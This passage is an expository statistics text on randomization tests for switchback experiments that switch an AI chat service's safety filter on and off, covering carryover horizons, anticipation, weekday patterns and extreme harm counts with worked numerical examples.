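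Liu and Zhong's own procedure instead flips a separate coin for each kept section, which allows 64 redraws. With the difference in averages as the statistic, only the actual assignment gives a value as high as 5, so the p-value is 1/64, or 0.016. (As before, all-on and all-off count as a difference of zero.) With the statistic *T*, 14 of the 64 redraws give a value at least as high as the actual assignment does, so the p-value is 0.219. *T* has the same problem as the total harm on on-days in the eight-day example. It depends heavily on how many sections are on, because it divides by fixed probabilities and not by the actual numbers of on- and off-sections. All three p-values are valid if the company chose the method in advance.

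The company lost two of its eight sections because its blocks were too short to outlast the carryover. If blocks are longer than *m*, each block can be its own section and none is lost. In the service with daily blocks and hourly counts, if the carryover horizon were six hours, an analyst would ignore the first six hours of each day and run the basic test on the other 18. A rejection would then be evidence against the no-total-effect null. This is a good reason to make blocks longer than the expected carryover, even though longer blocks mean fewer coin flips.

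### Why the conditional test is valid

The proof starts by sorting all possible schedules into groups. Two schedules belong to the same group if the same sections are unmixed in both and the schedules agree everywhere else. Every schedule is in exactly one group, and redrawing whole kept sections always gives another schedule in the same group. The group in the 16-day example contains 64 schedules.

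Each focal period comes after at least *m* other periods in its section, so its recent history lies entirely within that section. That history is therefore all on or all off under every schedule in the group. The count depends only on this history, and under the null it is the same whether the history is all on or all off. So the company knows every count that the statistic uses, under every schedule in the group.

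This is why the test has to ignore the first *m* periods. If section 1 in the example changes from on to off, the count on day 3 may change, because day 3 comes right after section 1. The count on day 4 depends only on the settings on days 3 and 4, so it stays the same.

The redraw probabilities follow from the original coin flips. All the blocks in a section are on with probability Π *q<sub>k</sub>* and off with probability Π (1 − *q<sub>k</sub>*). Given that one of these happened, the chance that it was "on" is the first probability divided by their sum. Sections share no blocks, so the company can redraw each one independently.

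The proof of the basic test now applies within each group, and therefore to the whole test, as it did when the company conditioned on the number of on-days.

### Sections chosen too late

The proof fails if the analyst draws the section boundaries after seeing the schedule. Suppose the settings over six days are on, on, off, off, on, on, and the analyst treats each unbroken run as a section. One redraw switches the middle run on, so all six days are on. If that had been the actual schedule, the analyst would have drawn one section with five focal days instead of three sections with one each. The two schedules would lead to different tests, so they can't belong to the same group.

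Zhang and Zhao describe a similar flaw in a published method, the "balanced permutation test". It compares the actual assignment only with assignments in which exactly half of the treated units keep their treatment. The actual assignment doesn't meet this condition, so these comparison sets don't divide the assignments into groups. Other researchers had already found numerical examples in which the method gave too many false positives.

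A company may also have several reasonable ways to form sections, such as pairing days 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, or starting the pairs from day 2. Running both versions and reporting the lower p-value would raise the error rate. Under Zhang and Zhao's theory, the analyst can pick one version at random, without regard to the schedule or the counts. The analyst can also average the p-values, but the error rate may then be up to twice the threshold, so rejecting at the 5% level requires an average of 0.025 or lower.

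### Other reasons for a rejection

The conditional test compares two kinds of exposure, but it also assumes that each kind always has the same effect, whatever the rest of the assignment looks like. If that assumption is false, the test may reject even though neither kind is better than the other. Puelz, Basse and colleagues (2021) discuss the general problem in *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Randomization Tests of Causal Effects Under General Interference*.

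In a switchback experiment, this can happen when *m* is too short. Suppose users need two days to find new wordings, so harm is 4 on the first two days of any run of on-days and 10 on all other days. Leaving the filter on permanently still does not reduce harm in the long run. But if the company assumes a one-day carryover and uses two-day sections, an on-section that follows an off-day has a count of 4 on its focal day, so the filter again appears to work.

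A longer *m* is safer against carryover, because carryover that ends after one day has also ended after two. But it leaves fewer focal periods and perhaps fewer kept sections.

Even when the assumptions hold, a rejection doesn't establish an average reduction, as the filter that helps on Monday and hurts on Tuesday showed.

### Earlier tests for networks

The idea behind Liu and Zhong's test comes from experiments on people who influence one another. In a social network, a researcher may want to know whether treating one person affects that person's friends. The null hypothesis of no spillover still allows the treatment to affect the treated person, so it determines only some outcomes. The solution, which Puelz and colleagues say Aronow first formulated in 2012, is to use only some of the people and only some of the possible assignments, chosen so that the null determines every outcome the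 test uses.

Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015) turned this into a general method in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*. They describe it as analysing an "artificial experiment" inside the real one. The simplest case is a population of pairs, such as couples. The researcher picks one person in each pair as the focal unit, then redraws only the partner's treatment. Each focal person's treatment stays the same, so under the null of no spillover their outcome does too. If both partners were focal, the researcher couldn't redraw either one's treatment.

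Athey and colleagues require the researcher to choose the focal units without looking at the assignment, which can waste data. Basse, Feller and Toulis (2018) relaxed this rule in *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units*. They analysed an experiment on student absenteeism in Philadelphia that randomly chose households and then treated one student in each. A researcher who picks one student per household in advance will sometimes pick a treated student, who can't be used to test whether the treatment spilled over to others in the household. Basse and colleagues instead picked an untreated student after seeing the assignment, which raised the test's power by roughly a third.

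Their general theorem shows when this is allowed. If the choice of units depends on the actual assignment, the researcher must redraw assignments from their distribution conditional on that choice. Liu and Zhong do the same when they discard mixed sections and calculate *r<sub>j</sub>* for the rest.

Finding a good set of units and assignments can be hard in a network. Puelz and colleagues use a table with a row for each unit and a column for each possible assignment, with a tick wherever the unit's exposure is one that the null covers. The researcher then searches for a set of rows and columns that intersect only at ticks. Zhang and Zhao point out that using more columns usually means using fewer rows. In an on-off experiment, the rows are periods, and their order in time makes the search easy. In the 16-day example, six focal days and 64 schedules form such a set.

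Researchers still apply this framework to new designs, such as experiments that vary the share of people treated in each cluster (*Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, 2026). The name "conditional randomization test" can cause confusion because it also refers to a method for selecting variables. That method doesn't require a randomized experiment, as Hemerik (2023) notes in *On the term "randomization test"*.

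### Comparing schedules in pairs

Zhong's alternative redraws the whole schedule from the original design, without dividing it into sections. It then compares each redraw with the actual schedule, using only the periods that are usable under both.

Suppose carryover lasts one day and the actual settings over eight days are on, on, off, off, on, on, off, off. Days 2, 4, 6 and 8 have unmixed histories because each follows a day with the same setting. Their counts are 4, 9, 5 and 8. One redraw has five off-days followed by three on-days. In that schedule, day 6 is an on-day right after an off-day, so only days 2, 4 and 8 can be compared. Under their actual settings, the off-days average 8.5 and the on-day has 4, so the difference (off minus on) is 4.5. Under their redrawn settings, the off-days average 6.5 and the on-day has 8, so the difference is −1.5, smaller than under the actual schedule.

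The company repeats this for many redraws and calculates the share in which the redrawn difference is at least as large as the actual one. To keep the error rate at 5%, it rejects only if this share is 2.5% or less.

The stricter threshold comes from a short argument in Liu and Zhong's appendix. We say that one schedule beats another if its difference on their shared periods is at least as large. Under the null, the counts in those periods are the same whichever of the two schedules the company ran, so at least one of them beats the other. Let *r* be the total probability of all the schedules that would lead to a rejection. If we draw two of these schedules at random, the second beats the first at least half the time. A random redraw from all the schedules is one of these with probability *r*, so it beats an average one of them with probability at least *r*/2. But a schedule leads to a rejection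 only if a redraw beats it with probability at most α/2, so *r* is at most α.

Zhong applied the test to a 2016 policing experiment in Bogotá that increased daily patrol time from 92 to 169 minutes at 756 of the city's 1,919 crime hotspots, chosen at random. The original analysts tested whether crime moved to nearby streets, but they re-randomized the patrols under the null hypothesis that patrols had no effect at all. They found some sign that property crime had moved and no significant sign that violent crime had. Zhong's test, which allows patrols to affect the streets that received them, found displacement of violent crime at the 10% level and none of property crime. A result at the 10% level is weak evidence, but the case shows that choosing the wrong null can change a study's conclusions.

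Halving the pairwise test's threshold guarantees control of its error rate but reduces its power. In Zhong's simulations the test controlled its error rate even without the halving, but contrived cases rule out a general proof. Zhong expects a conditional test to have more power where the researcher can construct a good one, and recommends the pairwise test where conditioning would leave few units or assignments.

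For a safety mitigation, the choice of test depends mainly on how long the blocks are compared with the carryover. With daily blocks and a few hours of carryover, the conditional test loses only the start of each day and is the better choice. With hourly blocks and a full day of carryover, a section would need 25 blocks with the same setting, which fair coin flips almost never produce, so the conditional test would have no usable data. The pairwise test would do little better, because it also needs periods with unmixed histories, which would be just as rare.

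## How effects persist through users and sessions

The conditional and pairwise tests both need a carryover horizon, which the company has to choose before the experiment starts. On a chat service, the choice depends on how one block's setting can still affect outcomes after the next block begins. The table lists five ways this can happen. The durations are initial guesses, which the company should replace with figures from its own logs.

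| Route | How long it might last | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations still open at the switch | Minutes or hours, days for a few | Share of each hour's messages in conversations that began before the switch |
| Stored memory | Until someone deletes the note | Date of each note, and the filter's setting at the time |
| Users who rephrase or leave after a refusal | Minutes for a new wording, weeks or more for a lost user | Retries and return visits, by the setting the coin assigned |
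| Account bans | Until the person opens a new account | Ban dates, and new accounts that share a device or payment card with a banned one |
| Attack prompts that users share | Until the company blocks the prompt | Times at which near-identical prompts arrive from unconnected accounts |

### Conversations and memory

A chat model rereads the conversation before writing each reply, so what it wrote under one setting can shape what it writes under another. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide* (2026) tested chatbots in conversations where a user with suicidal thoughts repeatedly declines advice to seek help and then changes the subject. The chatbots went back to recommending help in 54% of the 2,550 conversations, but the share ranged from 1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 99% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If a company switched off a system prompt that calls for such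 advice, some models might stop giving it at once, while others might keep returning to it for the rest of the conversation.

The gaps between messages roughly indicate how long conversations stay open. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of real chatbot conversations, users took an average of 26 minutes to send their next message on ChatGPT and 16 minutes on Grok. Those averages exclude the longest 1% of gaps, which matter most for a carryover horizon because someone can reopen a conversation from a week ago, and the model may then read all of it.

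Researchers often treat a conversation as finished after a period of silence. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a trial of nutrition chatbots, used a limit of five minutes, and *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) checked its results with a limit of 90 minutes. Such limits are useful for measuring how much people use a service, but to study carryover, the company should follow the whole thread, however long the pauses.

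Some services also keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Suppose a user tells the model, on a day when the filter is off, that they are a toxicologist who wants blunt answers, and the model stores this. The note may make harmful answers more likely weeks later, whether the filter is on or off by then. The company could stop the model from writing new notes during the experiment, but it would then be testing a slightly different service.

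### Users who learn, leave or share what works

*MonitrLLM* (2026) uses ordinary users' reports on their conversations to describe how users may give up, switch to another tool or try again after a poor answer. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) finds that users either escalate or stop when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word. A retry usually falls in the same block as the refusal, but a user who stops may be missing from many later blocks.

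Users who come back may not do so the next day. According to the survey in *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 26% of people who have used a language model use one daily, 33% several times a week and 15% about once a week. A weekly user whose request fails on Monday may try a new approach the following Monday. With daily blocks, the effect would first appear seven blocks later.

The best-known evidence that users of online services learn from experience comes from advertising. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured "ads blindness", a lasting change in how readily people click on search ads. *Focus on the Long-Term*, by the same researchers, finds that this change depends on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. By analogy, a filter that often blocks harmless requests could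 change how people use a chat service even after the filter is switched off.

The evidence from chat logs is mixed. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) finds that common phrasings from a user's first few sessions are 5 to 50 times more likely to appear in that user's later ones. But *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which follows users of Bing Copilot and users in the WildChat dataset, finds that they change comparatively little over time. Both results suggest that most people settle into habits early, which would limit carryover from ordinary users. Attackers have more reason to adapt, so the company shouldn't assume that they settle early too.

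To measure the effect on return visits, the company should compare everyone active on days when the filter was on with everyone active on days when it was off. Looking only at users who were refused would be misleading, because the filter affects who gets refused. A decline in visits alone isn't evidence of an effect, since chatbot use can fall anyway, as it did over seven weeks in every group of the nutrition trial.

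Bans are harder to deal with because they accumulate. Suppose a filter blocks nothing, but each night after an on-day the company permanently bans 5% of the remaining attackers using the evidence it collected. After 20 days, 36% of the attackers would be left if the filter were always on, and all of them would be left if it were always off. An experiment with ten on-days would end with 60%, but on any single day the same attackers would be active whether the filter was on or off. On-days and off-days would therefore have similar counts, and the experiment would miss most of the effect. Any carryover horizon that allowed for the bans would have to cover the whole experiment.

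Shared prompts can affect people who weren't using the service in the earlier block. Someone who finds a jailbreak on an off-day may post it that evening, and strangers may be using it by the next morning. Tracking individual accounts won't reveal this spread, so the company has to look for the same prompt coming from many unconnected accounts. The jailbreak can raise harm on later off-days, and also on later on-days if it gets past the filter.

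### Counting a conversation that crosses a switch

If conversations start evenly through the day and last an hour, about one in 24 will run past midnight. The company needs a rule for these conversations before the experiment starts, and there are three obvious options.

An analysis can assign a whole conversation to the block in which it started. Suppose a conversation begins at 11 p.m. on an off-day and, without the filter, would produce one harmful output an hour for four hours. The off-day's count is 1 if the filter comes on at midnight and blocks the last three outputs, and 4 if the filter stays off. The count for one day therefore depends on the next day's coin flip, which breaks the no-anticipation assumption even though no user knew the schedule. Assigning conversations this way also hides part of the filter's effect, because the filter lowers the count of an off-day.

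The company can avoid this by letting each conversation keep the setting it started with. But an attacker could then keep an unfiltered conversation open for days, and the filter would never be fully on or off across the service.

Counting each message in the hour the model sent it keeps the harm counts equal to what the service produced. The first part of a conversation can still influence the rest, but this is ordinary carryover, which the conditional test handles by ignoring the first *m* periods of each section. The bias returns only if conversations last longer than *m* periods.

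Dropping every conversation that is open at midnight can make a filter appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose ten risky conversations start every hour, and each produces one harmful output in its first few minutes whether the filter is on or off, so every day has 240 harmful outputs. Conversations last six hours with the filter off, but only one hour with it on because the warnings annoy people. An off-day loses the conversations that started in its last six hours and keeps 180 harmful outputs, while an on-day loses only those from its last hour and keeps 230, so the filter appears to raise harm by 28%.

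This is selection bias, and it arises whenever the mitigation changes how long conversations last. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, it was over 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who want a long conversation may also invite such messages, but a mitigation that reduces them could plausibly shorten conversations.

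Long conversations also differ from short ones in how often users report failures. In *MonitrLLM*, users did so in 30% of conversations with a follow-up prompt and 12% of those without one. A rule that removes mostly long conversations therefore changes the mix of conversations being tested, even if the mitigation doesn't affect their length. Assigning by message is the safest of the three rules for testing the service's total harm.

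### Testing whether a horizon is too short

Liu and Zhong test the hypothesis that carryover ends after *m* periods. Their test assumes no anticipation and uses pairs of neighbouring sections. In each pair, the company takes the average count in the second section, ignoring its first *m* periods. If the hypothesis is true, the setting of the last block in the first section can't affect that average. The test compares averages that followed an on-block with averages that followed an off-block, then redraws the settings of only those earlier blocks, using their original odds and keeping all other assignments fixed. The second section may contain a mixture of on and off.

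Suppose the invented service runs for 16 days with daily blocks and hourly counts, and the company wants to test a horizon of six hours. Each day is a section. The table gives each even-numbered day's average hourly harm count from 6 a.m. onwards.

| Pair of days | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 | 11–12 | 13–14 | 15–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting on the odd day | on | off | off | on | on | off | on | off |
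| Setting on the even day | off | off | on | on | off | on | on | off |
| Even day's average from 6 a.m. | 45 | 60 | 49 | 36 | 46 | 48 | 35 | 61 |

Even-numbered days average 40.5 after an on-day and 54.5 after an off-day, a difference of 14. Carryover could go in either direction, so the company counts differences of either sign. If exactly four odd-numbered days are on-days, there are 70 ways to choose them, and only the actual schedule and the one with on and off swapped give a difference of 14 or more. The p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, so six hours is too short.

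The company can then try longer horizons. The hypotheses are nested, because if carryover has ended after six hours, it has also ended after 12. In Liu and Zhong's procedure, the company fixes a list of horizons in advance, say 2, 6, 12 and 18 hours, and tests them from shortest to longest, each at the 5% level, stopping at the first one it doesn't reject.

Testing the carryover lengths in increasing order keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%, even though testing several hypotheses usually raises it. Suppose carryover lasts 8 hours. Rejecting 2 or 6 hours is then correct, so the first possible mistake is rejecting 12. The procedure tests 18 hours only if it has already rejected 12, so it makes a false rejection only when it rejects 12, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

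The result is a lower bound on how long carryover lasts. If the procedure rejects 2 and 6 hours but not 12, the company can say with 95% confidence that carryover lasts more than 6 hours, but not that it ends by 12.

### Why a non-rejection proves little

With few pairs, the test may miss carryover. If the company had grouped the 16 days into two-day sections, as in the earlier example, there would be only four pairs and 16 redraws, so the p-value could never fall below 0.0625.

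Averaging can also hide an effect. Suppose the true horizon is eight hours, and the current count falls by 6 if the filter was on seven hours ago and by another 6 if it was on eight hours ago. In a test of the six-hour horizon with daily blocks, an on-day would lower the next day's count by 12 at 6 a.m. and by 6 at 7 a.m. The average reduction over the 18 hours the test uses would be 1 per hour. A statistic that gives more weight to the first few of those hours would be more sensitive, as long as the company chose it in advance.

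Liu and Zhong also warn that effects at different delays may cancel each other out. Bans after an on-day could lower harm the next day while attackers' new wordings raise it. The blocks that the test redraws also may not be the ones that caused the effect, as with the user who returns a week later. In their simulations, the test has less power to detect carryover that appears only after a long delay.

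If the company uses the first horizon that the procedure doesn't reject as *m* in the test of the filter, the proof of the conditional test no longer holds, because *m* was chosen from the data. Section boundaries drawn after the fact also break the proof. The company may also be most likely to stop too early when chance variation hides the carryover.

Liu and Zhong tried this shortcut in a simulated ride-hailing market. It rejected a true null between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, about as often as with an *m* fixed in advance. However, the two simulated pricing rules were identical, so there was no carryover and every *m* was long enough. The result is therefore little evidence that the shortcut works for a filter with strong temporary effects and no total effect, where a short *m* is most harmful.

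In experiments that give each person two treatments in turn, researchers take a similar shortcut by testing for carryover and pooling the two periods if they find none. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that pooling gives the correct average effect only if the average carryover is the same for both orders, which a test that finds no difference doesn't establish.

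Using separate data is safer. Bojinov and colleagues suggest running two experiments designed for different horizons, either on separate units or in two periods far enough apart. If the shorter horizon is long enough, the two estimates should differ only by chance. Their method of comparing the estimates relies on a normal approximation, so it needs many blocks. A company could also run Liu and Zhong's procedure on a pilot, choose *m* with a generous margin, and then start the main experiment.

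In *Carryover detection in switchback experimentation*, Missault and Masoero (2025) look for the same problem within one experiment. They estimate the effect under different assumptions about how long carryover lasts and test whether the estimates differ. For the earlier filter with lingering protection, comparing all on-days with all off-days gave a reduction of 3, while comparing only days with the same setting as the day before gave a reduction of 6. If chance can't explain a gap that large, the assumption of no carryover was wrong.

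Missault and Masoero test for error in the estimated effect, which is closer to what the company needs to know than Liu and Zhong's test for any influence of an old assignment on later counts. But Missault and Masoero's test compares estimates, so noise in those estimates makes the test noisy too. In the simulations in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025), the estimate that allowed for carryover avoided the bias of the simple estimate, but it was less precise when there was no carryover. Neither test can show that a horizon is long enough.

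### When the switching times leak

Suppose a filter is useless, but attackers believe it works and learn each day's setting a day ahead. They make 100 successful attacks a day, but when an on-day will be followed by an off-day, they postpone 30 of them to the off-day. If a fair coin decides each day's setting, on-days average 85 harmful outputs and off-days 115. Discarding the start of each block doesn't eliminate this false difference, because attackers reduce their activity before the switch. Even if the company uses only days with the same setting as the day before, on-days average 85 and off-days 100.

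Liu and Zhong test for anticipation with a version of the pairwise comparison. The company picks a cut-off time in advance, keeps the schedule fixed through the end of the block containing that time, and redraws all later blocks. It then compares each redraw with the actual schedule, using only the counts from before the two schedules first differ. If nobody anticipates, those counts are the same under both schedules. The test statistic measures whether counts tend to be higher or lower just before an on-period than just before an off-period. As with the other pairwise test, the company rejects the hypothesis of no anticipation only if the redraw's statistic is at least as large as the actual schedule's in 2.5% of comparisons or fewer.

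Most of the data cancel out of each comparison, leaving only the last count before the schedules diverge, relative to the average so far, and the setting that followed. With fair coins, half of the redraws first differ from the actual schedule at the first midnight after the cut-off, a quarter at the second, and so on. A one-sided test can therefore reject only if the last count was on the predicted side of the average at each of the first five midnights. The test would miss a leak that starts two weeks later, so the company should set the cut-off just before the suspected start of a leak.

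If traffic at 11 p.m. is always above average, the last hourly count of the day is also a poor choice, and daily totals would work better.

Attackers can react to the switching without knowing the schedule. They may notice that the setting changes only at midnight, and hurry on days when the filter is off in case it comes on the next day. The rush is the same whichever setting is drawn for the next day, so it isn't anticipation in the formal sense, and the test of the filter stays valid. However, the test measures the filter's effect in a service whose users expect it to come and go. Attackers might rush less if the company left the filter off permanently.

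### Carryover that fades but never ends

In many systems, carryover doesn't stop at an exact moment. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, assume that the influence of past settings shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each period. The mixing time is the number of periods in which the influence falls to about 37% of its former size. With a mixing time of four hours, at most 5% is left after 12 hours and 0.2% after 24. Under this assumption, the service may change in any way over time, and the analyst doesn't need to observe what carries the influence.

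One of their examples is a ride-hailing company that compares two rules for matching drivers to riders. One sends the nearest driver, and the other keeps drivers spread out. Just after a switch to the nearest-driver rule, that rule benefits from the good driver positions the other left behind. The experiment then understates how much better it is to keep drivers spread out, as happened with the filter whose protection lingered.

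Hu and Wager's remedy is to discard the first *b* periods of every block, as the conditional test does with *m*. Their bound on the bias from carryover is proportional to

*e*<sup>−*b*/*t*</sup> / (*l* − *b*),

where *l* is the length of a block and *t* the mixing time. If nothing is discarded, the guaranteed error of the simple on-off comparison shrinks only with the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving it takes eight times as long. With a suitable *b* it shrinks almost as fast as the square root, and halving it takes a little over four times as long.

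That improvement requires the effect to be about the same in the discarded periods as in the rest. If the blocks start at midnight and the company discards the first six hours, it learns nothing about the filter at night. Hu and Wager therefore propose a second estimate that uses some of the discarded periods. When two neighbouring blocks have the same setting, nothing switches between them, so the start of the second block is usable. If a fair coin decides each block's setting, this happens half the time, so the estimate gives those periods about double weight. It achieves the faster rate without assuming that the effect is about the same at night as during the day.

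If carryover fades gradually, any finite *m* is slightly too short, and the conditional test is no longer exactly valid. How far it is from valid depends on how much influence is left. Suppose a filter cuts harm by 60% when it comes on, the cut fades with a mixing time of four hours as users find new wordings, and nothing unusual happens when the filter goes off. Its total effect is almost zero. If daily averages otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 20%, a one-sided test at the 5% level has roughly these false rejection rates.

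| Hours discarded each day | Apparent reduction in harm | False rejections, 20 days | False rejections, 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 6% | 7% |

In a short experiment, an *m* too short to cover the tail of the carryover does little harm, because chance variation between days is much larger than the remaining bias. A longer experiment reduces the chance variation but not the bias, so it needs a longer *m*.

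If the carryover adds to the effect, setting *m* shorter than the true carryover leads to an underestimate. Bojinov and colleagues simulated a treatment that raises the outcome by 1 in the current period and in each of the next two, a total effect of 3. When they assumed that carryover lasted one period, the estimate averaged 2. When they assumed three periods, the average was correct, but the variance was 50% higher than when they assumed the true length of two.

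Hu and Wager say half a block may be a reasonable choice for *b*, and they recommend checking it with earlier experiments and partly simulated data. They don't offer a universal rule because the mixing time is hard to estimate. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* adds that longer carryover favours switching less often, while a large immediate effect favours switching more often. None of this helps with the banned attackers, because Hu and Wager assume that effects don't accumulate.

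## Seasonal patterns and extreme harm counts

Busy days and sudden attacks can reduce a randomization test's power. Unlike undetected carryover, they can't make the test invalid, because every redraw of the on/off schedule leaves each count on its own day. But a redraw that moves the busiest day from on to off changes the difference between on and off days a lot, whether or not the mitigation works. A real effect is then harder to distinguish from the large differences that arise by chance.

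### Ten weekdays and two designs

Use of AI models rises and falls with the working week. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests sent over a year to a platform that hosts thousands of models. Traffic peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings (in UTC) and fell overnight and at weekends. The study counted requests rather than harm, but harm counts will probably follow much the same cycle.

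Suppose a company tests a filter over two working weeks. It pairs the two Mondays, the two Tuesdays, and so on, then flips a coin for each pair to decide which day has the filter on.

| Pair | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm count with filter on | 16 | 17 | 33 | 51 | 15 |
| Harm count with filter off | 20 | 22 | 40 | 60 | 21 |

In every pair, the day with the mitigation on has the lower count, by an average of 6.2. Five coin flips allow 32 schedules, and only the actual one gives a difference that large, so the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031.

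Suppose the company had instead picked any five of the ten days at random. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* defines a switchback design this way, as a fixed number of time steps chosen without replacement. With the same counts, 74 of the 252 ways to pick five days from ten give a difference of 6.2 or more, so the p-value is 0.29.

The difference between weekdays explains the gap. The free draw can put both Thursdays in the on state or both in the off state, so the redrawn differences have a standard deviation of 10.1. When a coin flip determines only which Thursday is on, the standard deviation is 2.9.

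The redraw has to match the design that was run. A company that ran the paired design but redrew freely would lose most of its power here. If the two days in each pair were unusually different from each other, the same mistake would produce too many false positives. A company that drew the days freely could restrict the comparison to schedules with the same number of on-days in each pair as its own, but it would have to plan this before the draw. The resulting test would usually be weak, because only 32 of the 252 free draws split all five pairs into one on-day and one off-day. The rest split three pairs or one, and three split pairs can't give a p-value below 1/8.

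Pairing also has a drawback, because it leaves fewer possible schedules. With four pairs, the p-value can't fall below 1/16. Five pairs are enough for a one-sided test at the 5% level, but a company that also wants to detect an increase in harm needs six.

*Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* studies the same idea on a ride-sharing platform, with a second week that reverses every assignment of the first. It compares six designs, each at three average interval lengths, by adding made-up effects to the platform's real data. Balancing the weekly cycle reduced error the most, choosing a good average interval length helped moderately, and fine-tuning the switching times helped a little. One schedule had short intervals at busy times and long ones at quiet times, so that each interval would contain about the same number of events.

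If the second week reverses the first week's schedule, anyone who works out the rule can predict the second week's settings, and an attacker could wait for a day when the filter will be off. The company should therefore keep the rule secret. Because the second week's settings depend on the first week's, the company also can't use Liu and Zhong's redraw probabilities, which assume an independent draw for each block. With daily blocks and a few hours of carryover, it can instead drop the start of each day and swap whole days within pairs.

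### Adjusting for the calendar

A company that didn't pair its days can still remove much of the weekly cycle from the counts by using calendar variables chosen in advance, as Liu and Zhong suggest. Suppose that in the month before the experiment, the service averaged 20 harmful outputs on Mondays, 20 on Tuesdays, 40 on Wednesdays, 60 on Thursdays and 20 on Fridays. The company subtracts each weekday's average from the experiment's ten daily counts. The on-days are 3 to 9 below their usual level, and the off-days are 0 to 2 above it. Even with the free draw, no other schedule separates the on-days from the off-days as well, so the p-value falls from 0.29 to 1/252, or 0.004.

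This is valid because the company subtracts the same numbers however the coins land. A bad forecast lowers the test's power but leaves the test valid. If the old logs came from a quiet month in which every weekday averaged 20, subtracting 20 from every count would change nothing, and the p-value would still be 0.29. Old forecasts can become inaccurate quickly. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, daily requests rose through the middle of 2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and declined into early 2026. Comparing days one week apart depends less on old data.

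The company can also estimate the weekly pattern from the experiment's own data, for example with a regression. If the regression includes the on-off setting, the company has to rerun it for every redraw.

Adjusting for the calendar date is safe because a filter cannot affect it. Adjusting for traffic during the experiment is riskier because a filter can change how much people use the model. Suppose a filter does not reduce harmful outputs but annoys people, so that conversations fall from 10,000 a day to 8,000 while harmful outputs stay at 100. Harmful outputs per conversation rise from 1% to 1.25%, and a company that divides by traffic will wrongly conclude that the filter is dangerous. Dividing by the traffic that the company expected before the experiment avoids this problem.

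### When the effect follows the calendar

The filter's effect may also vary with the calendar. Suppose a filter catches harmful requests in a work setting and misses most others, so that it removes 20 harmful outputs a day from Monday to Friday and none at weekends. An experiment on ten weekdays would find a reduction of 20 a day, but the average over a full week is 14.3. The test is still valid for the days it covers, but it provides no information about periods the experiment left out, such as weekends, school holidays or election campaigns.

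Effects that change sign are harder to detect. If a filter removes 10 harmful outputs on each weekday and adds 25 on each weekend day, its total effect over a week is zero, so a difference in averages over whole weeks will probably miss it. The company could choose in advance to use the weekday or weekend difference, whichever is larger in absolute value, as its test statistic.

*Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (Hu, 2026) shows that the error in an estimated effect has two sources. Variation in the baseline causes error when one setting is overrepresented at busy times. Variation in the effect itself causes error when the hours lost to carryover are unusual, such as the night hours after a midnight switch.

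Hu also explains that fixed alternation is hard to repair because any regular schedule can line up with some other regular pattern. A block length that doesn't divide evenly into a day avoids matching the daily cycle, but the schedule can still match another one, such as the schedule of another team's experiment.

### One attack in eight days

Extreme counts are harder to predict than weekday patterns. In the eight-day basic test, the counts were 3, 4, 2 and 5 with the mitigation on and 7, 9, 6 and 8 with it off, which gave a p-value of 1/70. Suppose a coordinated attack on day 5, when the mitigation was on, raises that day's count from 2 to 200.

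The on-days now average 53 and the off-days still average 7.5. Of the 70 schedules with four on-days, 35 have day 5 off, and all 35 make the mitigation look better than the actual schedule does. Counting the actual schedule too gives 36, so the p-value is 36/70, or 0.51.

Even if the mitigation had prevented every harmful output on the other three on-days, the p-value would still be 36/70 if it could do nothing about the attack. When one day has more harm than all the others combined and the mitigation can't affect it, a test based on the difference in averages can reject the null hypothesis only if that day is randomly assigned to the off state. With equal numbers of on-days and off-days, this happens half the time, so the power is at most 50%. Adding ordinary days doesn't raise this limit unless their combined harm exceeds that of the attack.

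To reduce the problem, the company ranks the days from 1 for the lowest count to 8 for the highest and adds up the ranks of the on-days. The day of the attack gets rank 8 whether the attack produced 200 harmful outputs or 200,000. The on-days have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 8, which sum to 14. Twelve of the 70 schedules give a sum of 14 or less, so the p-value is 12/70, or 0.17.

That is still not significant, because one bad day is a large share of four on-days. In a 20-day experiment with ten on-days, if nine of them had the lowest counts and the tenth had the attack, the rank sum would give a p-value of 0.0008. The difference in averages would still give at least 0.5 if the attack outweighed the counts from all the other days.

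Some bursts last longer. *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. At least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women, according to the article. A burst that long would have covered a whole eight-day experiment and added harm in both states, whereas a one-day attack adds harm in only one.

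### Choosing a statistic for extreme counts

The table compares several statistics on the eight days with the attack. For the last two, suppose that one account produced 198 of the 200 harmful outputs on day 5, and that every other harmful output in the experiment came from a different account.

| Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|
| Difference in average counts | 36/70 = 0.51 |
| Difference in average logarithms | 36/70 = 0.51 |
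| Average counts, each day capped at 20 | 36/70 = 0.51 |
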